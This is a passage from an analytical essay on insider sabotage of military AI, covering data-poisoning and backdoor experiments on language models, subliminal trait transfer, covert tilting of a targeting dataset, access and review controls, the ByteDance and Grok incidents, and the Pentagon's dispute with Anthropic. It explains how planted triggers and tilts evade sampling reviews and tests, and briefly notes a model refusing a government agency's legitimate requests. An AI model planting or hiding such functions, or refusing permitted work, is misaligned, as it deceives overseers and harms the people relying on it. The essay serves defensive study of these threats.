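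One-way links are less useful here than in a weapon system, because an image recogniser has to accept whatever is in front of the camera, including anything an adversary puts there. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of poisoning in military object detection, describes attacks that change labels or add a small trigger to some training images, so that the model learns to associate the trigger with a class of object. It concentrates on visible patches, on the grounds that strict security around military data and cameras makes invisible changes to images unrealistic.

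That reasoning assumes an outside attacker, but a labeller works inside the protection. The conclusion may still hold for him, because his trigger has to appear in front of a real sensor years later, and an accomplice can more easily paint a visible pattern on a truck than reproduce invisible noise.

### The experiment with 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports what was then the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining data, run by researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a percentage of the training text, which for a large model means an impractical number of documents. The researchers tested whether the absolute number of poisoned documents matters instead.

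The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount. This made 24 combinations, and they ran each three times, for a total of 72 models.

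The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to write gibberish after a certain phrase and normal text otherwise. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without any further training. They measured it by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes more random, and compared what the models wrote after 300 test passages with and without the phrase. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

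The attack didn't work with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise was above 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack therefore worked on the largest model even though it trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In Anthropic's published curves, the rise ended at about 240 for the smallest model and at 400 or more for the larger ones.

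Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained an existing model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

The experiments have considerable limits. Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour anyone could plant, and the researchers didn't put these models through the later training that turns a raw model into a product. When they planted a different behaviour, a switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

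### What one person could supply

If a few hundred examples are enough, a labeller who handles 500 a day could supply them in an afternoon, which defeats separation of duties. Anthropic argued that its result helps defenders more than attackers, partly because attackers' main difficulty was already getting their material into the training data, but an insider already has that access.

If a programme limits each person to 1% of the training data, one person can still contribute 10,000 examples to a set of a million. The limit would have to be an absolute number, and nobody knows the right number for behaviours researchers haven't tried.

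Having a second person check the data is practical only for small sets. If 250 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned, a reviewer who picks 119 at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one. For the same chance with the largest model in the experiment, the reviewer would have to read about 3.1 million documents, assuming 1,000 tokens each, which would take 26 years of full-time work at a minute per document. Military datasets are often closer to the smaller case, but the reviewer also has to recognise the poisoned example, and a truck with the wrong label may be harder to spot than gibberish.

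### More useful behaviour, and larger models

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a behaviour that a saboteur would probably want more than gibberish. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to train the models into agents that operate a computer. When the hidden condition occurred, the agent was supposed to run a command of the attacker's choice.

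When the condition was something that turns up in ordinary work, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. With a rare string as the condition, the largest model did so on only 10.5%. Without the condition, the models almost never produced the command, and they scored about as well as clean models on tests of ordinary ability, so those scores alone would have given an evaluator no reason for suspicion.

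The number of documents was much larger than 250. A run with 2,500 poisoned documents, using the rare string, produced the command on only 1.4% of requests. This was a single run, but it suggests that 250 documents are not enough in every case. By the same proportion, 0.1% would have been about 500,000 poisoned documents. The number of examples matters most for people who handle them one at a time. No labeller could write 500,000 by hand, but someone who runs the collection software could add that many about as easily as 250.

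Researchers have also found that some planted behaviours survive later safety training.

No published experiment appears to have poisoned the pretraining of a model as large as the most capable current systems, which have far more than 13 billion weights. Hu and colleagues expect the danger at that size to be at least as great, because poisoning worked better on larger models in their tests. They tested only three sizes, which is a thin basis for that forecast, and they didn't test planted behaviour that adapts to its circumstances instead of repeating a fixed command. The evidence on fine-tuning extends to a commercial model, since Souly and colleagues also poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through its maker's own fine-tuning service.

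Frontier scale isn't relevant to many military uses, because a recogniser that has to run on an aircraft, for example, may be smaller than any of these models. The greater uncertainty is that most of these results come from text, and a network trained on photographs may need more or fewer poisoned examples.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A reviewer who reads every example could still miss the problem. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass a trait to another model through data that seem to have nothing to do with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, which goes like this:

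1. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when both models shared an origin, and not between models that had started from different random weights. A simplified calculation shows why a shared origin should matter. Suppose the student has weights *w*₀ and the teacher has the same weights plus a small change *δ*, which contains the love of cats. For a given input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by roughly *Jδ*, where *J* is the matrix that turns small changes in the weights into changes in the output. If the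 student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by *η* *J*ᵀ*Jδ*. The overlap between that movement and the teacher's change is

*δ* · *η* *J*ᵀ*Jδ* = *η* ‖*Jδ*‖²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whether the input is about cats or numbers. If the student started from different weights, it would have a different *J*, and nothing would guarantee the sign.

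Later work has loosened this condition. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested small models, mostly with 160 million weights, and found some transfer without a shared origin, though it was much weaker. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than every control, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training text, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found that transfer is less reliable between model families than within one.

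The effect also seems fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, and appeared only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. It also depended on the standing instructions given to the model. In one case, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the instructions it had seen in training and 13% without them, compared with 9% for a model without this training. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, agree that full fine-tuning usually prevents transfer, but found that other ways of restricting how far a model can change, and even adding more data, strengthen it. Tang and colleagues got transfer with full fine-tuning in one small model, so full fine-tuning is not a dependable defence.

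A small military team might meet the favourable conditions without intending to. Low-rank adaptation is attractive to teams with little computing power, and a team that uses its current model to write training data for the next version may well build both on the same base model.

A reviewer of such data sees lists like 845, 778, 982, and every line passes. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched them only in how often each number occurred. The new lists kept 40–92% of the effect in one family of models and 5–36% in another. At least part of the signal was therefore in how often certain numbers appeared across thousands of lists, not in any single list. To find it, a reviewer would need comparable data from an untouched model and some idea of what a difference meant. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary-looking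 text could pass a trait even between model families despite filtering, with success depending on the poisoned share of the data.

A two-person rule for data therefore needs a reviewer who asks which model produced the examples and under what instructions. The reviewer will depend on records that the person who ran that model may have written. These experiments mostly planted fondness for animals, public figures or countries, and none planted a preference about targets.

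### The curator who tilts a targeting dataset

A planted function doesn't have to wait for a hidden condition. Suppose that 1% of the large trucks in the area the launcher recogniser watches are launchers. Curators often balance a rare class by giving the network equal numbers of launchers and ordinary trucks, because otherwise it would see too few launchers to learn from. This changes how the network weighs evidence. Take a photograph with features that are 20 times as common in pictures of launchers as in pictures of other trucks:

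| Share of launchers | Odds after seeing the photograph | Chance that it shows a launcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as on the ground | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| 50%, as in the balanced dataset | 20 to 1 | 95% |

Engineers know this and can correct for it afterwards. But suppose a curator balances the photographs from only one border region and lets the team believe that the whole collection reflects how often launchers actually appear. The network will then report too many launchers in that region every day, even though every photograph is genuine and every label is correct.

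This is a planted function, because the curator knows what his selection will do and conceals it from the people who authorise the system. Even if they received every photograph, he hasn't disclosed the function, just as handing over source code doesn't disclose a function hidden in it. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, also treats poisoning with a trigger as a special case of targeted poisoning. Researchers make a similar distinction for secret loyalties, where someone makes a model serve a particular person or state without disclosing it. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a range from a narrow trigger to a loyalty that is always active, and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines them by non-disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The curator need not serve anyone else, so his tilt could be a planted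 function without being a secret loyalty.

The definition is hard to apply because a careless curator could produce exactly the same dataset. So could a curator who recorded that he would rather flag ten trucks than miss a launcher, and had the authorising office's approval. A strange pattern repeated in 250 photographs is at least evidence of a purpose, whereas a tilt nearly always has an innocent explanation. An investigator would have to find out what the curator knew and whom he told. That is easier if the programme makes curators record the proportions they chose and why, because any unrecorded departure then needs explaining. A curator who discovers an accidental tilt and decides to keep quiet has planted it from that moment, like the programmer who conceals a colleague's error.

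Tilting a model's behaviour through its training data probably requires influencing a large share of that data, and few labellers control that much. A curator may be able to do it by changing one number in a filtering script.

Ordinary tests can catch the tilt because it is always active. But developers commonly test on photographs set aside from the same collection, and in a balanced sample the network's 95% would look accurate. Someone else would have to gather test photographs in the proportions found on the ground.

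The nuclear rules might never require that test, because the recogniser sends no critical signal and classifies the truck as a launcher before an operator enters any targeting data.

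## Access, approval and vetting for data and training teams

Nobody can find a planted function by reading a network's weights, but someone has to plant it through an action such as entering a false label, editing a filtering script, changing a setting or swapping a file. Rules about who may do these things, and who else must agree, work even if nobody understands the finished network, so they are a natural first measure for a team that trains models.

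Data and training teams have four things to protect: the dataset, the reward specification, the training run and the weights file it produces. The dataset consists of the examples and their labels. The reward specification determines which behaviour training strengthens, and includes the loss formula, any reward code and the raters' guidelines. A training run is one execution of the training program, with its settings, starting weights and machines.

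| Control | Dataset | Reward specification | Training run | Weights file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named changes | A name on every label, deletion and filter | A signature on every edit, as for source code | A log of every start, restart and changed setting | A link from every file to a recorded run |
| Two-person approval | Cheap for scripts and batches, expensive for single labels | Easy, because it is short | Easy at the start, harder once the run is going | Easy, with two signatures before release |
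| Split roles | Different people collect, label and select | The author does not also rate the answers | The operator cannot edit the logs | The signer did not train the model |
| Bar on changing sides | Testers do not join the data team | Testers do not join the team that writes it | Testers do not join the team that runs it | Adds little |
| Vetting | Hard with hundreds of labellers | A few people | A few people with a lot of power | A few people |

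### Putting a name on each change

Labelling tools usually store the account behind each label, so keeping a named record takes little extra work, provided labellers sign in with something harder to borrow than a password. The record has to cover deletions too. If a curator removes 300,000 photographs with one line of a script, nobody can check that decision later unless the team kept the originals.

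Weights are easier to control than source code in one respect, which is that engineers rarely edit them by hand. A programme can therefore reject any weights file that doesn't match the logged output of an approved run. Legitimate exceptions, such as rounding the weights so that a network fits a small processor on an aircraft, each need their own log entry.

A record of who labelled what helps most once the team suspects someone. If a programme suspends a labeller, it can delete everything he labelled and train again from random weights, since training further from the old weights might leave any behaviour he planted in place. Retraining might take days for a small recogniser but could take months for a large language model, and managers facing that delay would be tempted to decide that the labeller was probably honest.

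Vetting leaves a gap for data from people outside the organization. A public dataset comes with its publisher's name at best, but not the names of the people who labelled it.

### Ten million photographs and 200 labellers

Suppose, with invented figures, that the launcher recogniser needs 10 million labelled photographs and that 200 people label 50,000 each. At 500 a day, each person takes 100 working days, so the job takes 20,000 person-days. Suppose also that honest labellers get 1% of their labels wrong.

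Checking a sample takes less work. Five reviewers working at the same speed for the same 100 days can check 250,000 photographs, or 2.5% of the set. If one labeller deliberately mislabels 250 photographs, the sample will include about six of them on average, and the chance that it includes none is 0.2%. In the text experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough, though photographs may need more or fewer.

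But the reviewers also find honest mistakes. They check 1,250 photographs from each labeller, and expect 12 or 13 errors from an honest one and about 19 from the saboteur. By chance, around ten of the 199 honest labellers will have 19 or more. Unless a reviewer notices that the false labels have something in common, the saboteur looks like one of the more careless labellers.

The labour-intensive option is to have two people label every photograph without seeing each other's answers, and to send disagreements to a third person. The second round of labelling takes another 20,000 person-days. The two labellers will disagree on about 200,000 photographs, which will take the third person 400 person-days to resolve. This works very well against a lone saboteur, because the second labeller will contradict all but two or three of his 250 false labels.

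If a computer pairs the 200 labellers at random, any two of them will share about 500 photographs, and nobody else will look at those unless the two disagree. Two saboteurs working together could therefore mislabel all 500 without a third person checking. The programme can't lower that average, because there are 10 million photographs and only 19,900 possible pairs. But it can make sure that people who work for the same employer or at the same site never share a photograph.

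A second labeller doesn't help with everything:

| What someone does | Does a second labeller help? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Enters false labels alone | Yes | |
| Uses two accounts | No, one person supplies both answers | Issuing each account in person, with a smart card |
| Writes a wrong rule into the labelling guidelines | No, both labellers follow it | A second person who approves the guidelines |
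| Changes the mix of photographs with a filter | No, every label is correct | A second person who reads the script and compares the counts |
| Supplies altered photographs with correct labels | No, both labellers are right | Records of where each photograph came from |
| Edits the labels after approval | No | A fingerprint of each approved batch |

Labelling guidelines matter more than any one labeller. If their author writes that a truck under a tarpaulin counts as an ordinary truck, 200 honest people will mislabel every covered launcher, and comparing the two labels on each photograph won't reveal the error. Guidelines may be only 20 pages long, so a second person can review them carefully. Likewise, if a model suggests labels for people to confirm, two people may accept the same wrong suggestion, so at least one of them should label without seeing it.

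In a set of 10 million photographs, reviewers mostly approve batches rather than individual photographs. One person submits 10,000 labelled photographs. Another compares the counts for each class, region and labeller with earlier batches, checks a sample, and signs the batch's fingerprint. The signature means that the process looked normal, but no second person will have looked at most of the photographs. Fingerprinting the whole set is quick by comparison. At 5 megabytes per photograph, the set is 50 terabytes, which a computer processing a gigabyte a second can fingerprint in about 14 hours.

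### Rewards and runs

A second person can read every line of a reward specification, but its effects are hard to predict. Suppose the loss treats a missed launcher as ten times as bad as a false alarm, and someone proposes changing the ten to a two. The reviewer can see the new number but can't tell how many more launchers the trained network will miss. Requiring a small trial run with each value before approval would help.

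Two people can also approve the settings and the data before a training run starts. But a large run may last for weeks, and engineers step in when something goes wrong, sometimes at night. They might restart from a saved copy, skip a batch of data that caused an error, or reduce the step size. Each intervention gives an insider a chance to change the result.

Unlike a missile crew, a training team can nearly always undo its actions. One engineer could therefore act at once and a second could review the action the next day. If the second engineer objects, the team restores the last copy of the model saved before the action and loses a day of computing. This only works if the first engineer can't delete the saved copies or edit the logs.

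### Splitting roles, changing sides and vetting

A military team of eight can't give each task to a different person. The most useful split is probably between the curator and whoever gathers the test photographs, because a curator who biases a dataset can hide it if they also choose the test photographs. The next most useful split is between the people who run the machines and the people who keep the logs.

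The US Air Force's three-year bar covers only verifiers who become developers. A training team could reasonably bar the opposite move as well, since a curator who becomes a tester can avoid testing the cases where he skewed the data. A team that uses a language model to write training examples shouldn't check them with the same model or a closely related one, because related models can share a trait that no reviewer sees in the text.

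Vetting is hardest to apply to labellers. At the rate of one in 10,000 assumed for the hypothetical team of developers, the chance that at least one of 200 labellers is malicious is about 2%, four times the figure for 50 developers. Commercial labelling often goes to contractors with high turnover, and the nuclear reliability programmes, with their medical reviews and daily observation, wouldn't suit that workforce. It makes more sense to vet the guideline authors, curators and machine operators thoroughly and to treat the labels as untrusted data.

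### An intern at ByteDance

Two incidents at AI companies show how controls like these hold up, though neither involved a weapon or a hidden trigger.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern that August. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the company said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team. It said its commercial projects and large models were unaffected.

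Many of the repeated claims about the case are unconfirmed. Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, puts the damage at $10 million in its headline. Rumours also spread that the sabotage had disrupted a training system with more than 8,000 graphics processors. ByteDance called the reports of millions in losses "grossly exaggerated" and denied the claim about the processors, according to International Business Times' *TikTok Owner Fires Intern For Sabotaging AI Research, Downplays Damage*. Quinn's *ByteDance Sacks Intern After AI Interference* describes a doctoral student who was apparently unhappy with how the company allocated its resources. The dismissal and the accusation are well established, but the public account comes almost entirely from the employer.

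If that account is right, the intern sabotaged the training process, and nothing suggests a planted function. A wrecked training run is usually easy to notice, because the model doesn't learn. The reported motive was a grievance, which is the usual motive in the CERT cases. ByteDance stressed that the intern had never worked in its AI Lab, so access limits between teams may have contained the damage. The company's statement, as reported, doesn't explain how the intern got access to the training tasks or who noticed the sabotage, so it is unclear which control failed.

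### Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which replies to users on the social network X. Like most chatbots, Grok has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator supplies along with each conversation. On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed it without authorisation. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about other things.

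VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's explanation. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had got round the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI announced three measures:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, so that anyone could see and comment on each change.
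- It would add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team, working around the clock, to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports.

This was the second such episode in three months. In February xAI had blamed a former OpenAI employee for a prompt change, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*.

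xAI had a review rule, but one person could bypass it, as in some of the CERT cases. The second measure was therefore the important one, though it only helps if the system blocks unreviewed changes, because a written policy would not have stopped the change that night.

The incident was also easy to deal with. A prompt is ordinary text, so xAI could read the change and restore the old version, and users noticed the behaviour quickly because it was so odd. If the same person had altered the fine-tuning data, xAI would have had to go back to earlier weights, and it couldn't have posted the change on GitHub in a form that anyone could judge. The measures xAI announced cover prompts and answers but don't mention data or weights.

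A military programme can't publish its instructions, but it could send every change to a government office outside the development team. People with no stake in the release would then see each change, which is part of the benefit of publication.

### What the guidance and the law ask for

NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A, July 2024) adds AI tasks to its general framework for secure software. It recommends that developers protect training data and weights from unauthorised access and change, check for signs of poisoning and tampering before training, and record where their data came from when they know. The general framework includes review by a code's owners among its examples of good practice. All of this is voluntary, and developers decide who counts as authorised, so it offers little protection against an insider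 who has been given access.

In May 2025, the National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. Its most relevant advice is to sign the original dataset and to have anyone who revises it sign the revision. It also recommends a provenance record that people can add to but not rewrite. These measures would let a training team trace each change to the person who signed it. The agencies left developers to decide whether a second person must approve a revision and how much one person may contribute.

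In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of its tool for signing a model's finished weights. The tool signs a list of fingerprints of the model's files, so a change to a single weight will show up. But an insider who is allowed to sign can sign a model he has sabotaged.

A team could use the same method on its dataset, settings and training code, so that the signed weights file refers to signed versions of all three. The link between the weights and the data would still be only as reliable as the person or machine that recorded the training run.

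The US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 became law in December 2025. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems. Section 1513 requires a security framework for the AI that the department buys, and procurement officials are to build that framework into contracts. It must cover insider threats, data poisoning and tampering, among other risks, and a progress report to Congress was due in June 2026. Congress didn't specify how many people must approve a dataset or who must be vetted, so a contractor's duties depend on what the Pentagon writes.

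### The supplier as an insider

A programme that starts from a company's model gives that company an insider's access, because the company chose the training data, wrote the reward function and held the weights before the programme saw any of them. A signature on the model file only confirms that the programme received the file the company meant to send.

American law calls this supply chain risk. Section 3252 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines it as the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The subversion can happen at any stage from design to maintenance, and its purpose must be to spy on the system or to block, disrupt or degrade it. A maliciously introduced "unwanted function" is very close to a planted function. The Pentagon's contracting rules use the same definition in DFARS's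 *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022).

Before excluding a supplier under this law, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials, decide in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The energy secretary has a similar power that covers nuclear weapons and allows bans of up to two years, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*.

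### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon used these powers against Anthropic, whose Claude models US defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the background. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and on 3 March the Pentagon formally designated it a supply chain risk.

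Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the Pentagon's case in a four-page memo. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the department would be running a black box, possibly with hidden biases or backdoors, controlled by a hostile party. His evidence of hostility was the company's insistence on its terms, its statements to the press, and questions its leadership had raised about the use of Claude in an operation. In court, the government stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model and argued instead that the company might deliver a poisoned new version.

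Anthropic replied that once it hands over the model, it can't access, change or shut it down, or see what the department asks it. Its two restrictions were contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce. The Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it. The department had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic called the designation retaliation for its public views.

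Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the second ruling.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
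| Does motive matter? | Yes, the law is aimed at covert sabotage | No, it is enough to "manipulate" how a product works |
| Milder measures | The Pentagon didn't show that it had considered any | The secretary could choose a clean break |
| Warning the company first | Required | Not required, because the need was urgent |
| Anthropic's public criticism | The reason for the punishment | Not the cause, which was a contract dispute |
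| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, by two judges to one |

The appeals judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but they considered the question to be "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the government could otherwise designate as a supply chain risk any contractor that enforced terms it disliked.

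The exclusion remains in force, so the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

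Anthropic's restrictions weren't planted functions, because the company told the Pentagon about them. The appeals court's reading of the law therefore covers much more than sabotage. The distinction between disclosed restrictions and planted functions is less clear for refusals that a company trains into a model, because the company can disclose its policy but can't list every request the model will refuse. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem.

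Both sides had a point on the technical question. The Pentagon's testers give a new model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with baselines. These tests can find refusals, but they may well miss a poisoned update that behaves normally until a hidden condition is met. That weakness applies to every supplier's models, so replacing Anthropic with another company would not fix it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

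The remaining issue was trust, and the government's best argument is that a supplier with a grievance is more dangerous than one without, even if both have the same opportunity for sabotage. The nuclear reliability programmes also remove people without proof of wrongdoing. The Pentagon could have done the equivalent by ending the contract, and Anthropic had offered to help with the changeover. The dispute was over the label and the scope of the ban.

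Punishing suppliers who speak up can also deprive buyers of information they need. Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons, for example, was partly that Claude wasn't reliable enough for them. If suppliers learn that such warnings can lose them business, some will keep quiet.

The Pentagon also broke its own rule on separating duties. Its regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. The department said his office had taken over such assessments after a reorganisation. The district court didn't accept this explanation, because nobody had amended the regulations.

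### A laboratory and a weapon programme

Commercial laboratories release models far faster than nuclear programmes change software. Anthropic released new Claude models on six dates in 2025. At that pace, about nine rounds of models would come out during the 18 months it took to clear the company, and about 18 during the Air Force's three-year bar on changing sides. (The government versions of Claude may follow a slower schedule than the public ones.)

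The largest AI laboratories employ thousands of people, recruit worldwide, and often lose employees to one another, whereas the military's reliability programme is meant for US citizens whom a superior observes often. Laboratories rarely disclose how many people could alter a model before release, so buyers have good reason to ask.

An AI laboratory has an advantage over the makers of missile software because a very large number of people use its public models and complain when something is wrong. Grok's users spotted the changed prompt within hours. But users test only the public version, so they would not notice a change made only to a military one.

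A military programme doesn't have to work at the laboratory's pace. Deployed models don't change by themselves, so the programme can keep one version for several years and have a small cleared team fine-tune it on photographs the programme collected. Some commanders will complain that the model is out of date. The team can put a name to every change, require second approvals and apply vetting throughout its own work, but people it has never met will still have done the pretraining, on text that nobody has read in full.

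## Independent verification of a trained model

A programme that can't vet everyone who shaped a model can try to check the model itself. In an NSCCA, verifiers allow for the possibility that a developer is hostile. They read the source code, rebuild the software, look for unused parts and establish that the system performs its authorised functions "and nothing else". Each step relies on a property of ordinary code that a neural network may lack.

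| What verifiers rely on | Ordinary code | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| They can read the source | Yes, if the code is small | They can read the training program and sample the data, but the weights mean nothing to a reader |
| They can rebuild the product exactly | Yes, with a reproducible compiler | Only with special software and a second training run |
| They can find and remove unused parts | Mostly, by measuring coverage | Hardly, because ordinary inputs use nearly all the weights |
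| They can check that it does nothing else | By reasoning about the code | Only by experiment, with patchy results |

### Do weights count as software?

The US Air Force wrote its manual for ordinary software, so applying it to weights requires interpretation. The manual's wording on data files probably covers weights, but its rules differ for source code, object code and constants, and weights don't clearly belong to any of these categories.

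One reading is that weights are code generated by a program. Engineers use programs to generate code, for example by turning a diagram of a control system into C. The Air Force's standard is that all source code, "including auto-generated code, should be intelligible and easily audited" by the verifiers. Nobody can read 23 million numbers and learn what a network will do when shown a truck under a tarpaulin, so weights fail this standard.

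If verifiers accepted a network's weights as constants, like the drag values in a program that predicts where a bomb will fall, almost any network could be certified. The only source code would be the short program that multiplies and adds, which verifiers can read in full, but the network's behaviour depends on the weights. Verifiers can compare a drag value with wind-tunnel measurements, but they have no measurement that shows what a weight should be.

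The closest fit may be a rough parallel in which the training data is the source code and the trained network is the object code. The Air Force says its rules generally apply to products of "automatic translation from a design language to an operational format", and training is automatic. But a collection of photographs isn't a design language, because no definition states what each photograph will do to the finished network. Verifiers couldn't learn this by looking at the photographs.

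The Air Force says only that source code "should" be intelligible, so the certifying office might not insist on it. The rule that verifiers check for "nothing else" is mandatory, so a network that couldn't meet it would need a formal deviation.

Several other rules would also cause trouble:

- Software may not be able to modify its own instructions or those of another application. A network with fixed weights complies. A network that kept learning in service would break the rule if weights count as instructions, and an agent that writes and runs its own code would break it on any reading.
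- Software that cancels critical signals or sends safing commands may not use any algorithm with random execution. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, although an operator can turn this off.
- Developers must break the software down by function and limit how the parts interact. Training does the opposite, since the same weights serve many functions.
- Components that affect critical signals may not run on general-purpose computers, which is where large models normally run. A small network on a dedicated chip might avoid this problem.

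### Looking for unused parts

The Air Force calls statement coverage a "conclusive method" of showing that ordinary code has no unused parts. This test is useless for a neural network, because processing a single photograph runs every statement in the network's code.

A better equivalent is to inspect the network's neurons, the units that add up weighted inputs and pass on a result. A verifier could run thousands of ordinary photographs through the network, note which neurons stay inactive, and delete them, on the theory that a planted function uses neurons that ordinary inputs don't activate. Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg tested this in *Fine-Pruning* (2018). It worked against simple planted functions, but they showed that an attacker who expects the deletion can train the network to use the same neurons for both ordinary photographs and the planted function. Combining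 deletion with further training on clean data worked better.

An insider on the development team would probably expect such a well-known check. Deleting inactive neurons is also risky when no one has sabotaged the network, because a neuron that stays inactive in testing may be needed to recognise a launcher half buried in snow.

### Why two honest training runs differ

If verifiers retrain the launcher recogniser on the same photographs, they will almost certainly fail to reproduce the developer's weights bit for bit, even if everyone is honest.

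Some of the reasons are easy to remove. The random starting weights and the random order of the photographs both come from a seed, a number that the developer can hand over. But *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that runs with the same seed, data order and software still diverged across three types of graphics processor (GPU), the chips that do most training.

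The main cause is rounding. Computers keep a fixed number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. If a computer kept three digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right would give 100, because each 0.4 would be rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU split it differently. The discrepancy starts in the last digit, but it can grow because every training step builds on the one before. Two networks trained this way can have similar overall accuracy and still classify particular photographs differently.

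Verifiers might decide to accept weights that match only approximately. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reproducing GPU calculations, warns that a malicious provider could hide small, harmful changes within such a tolerance. A planted function could be small enough to fit, and nobody has shown how small the tolerance must be to keep one out.

### Making a run repeatable

The simplest remedy is to buy the same type of GPU as the developer and use the deterministic mode that most training software offers, which slows training somewhat. As with a compiler, this doesn't help if someone has altered the supplier's own software, because both runs will use the altered software and produce the same weights. Training on two different makes of hardware would serve the same purpose as Wheeler's second compiler, but the two runs must then agree exactly despite differences in rounding.

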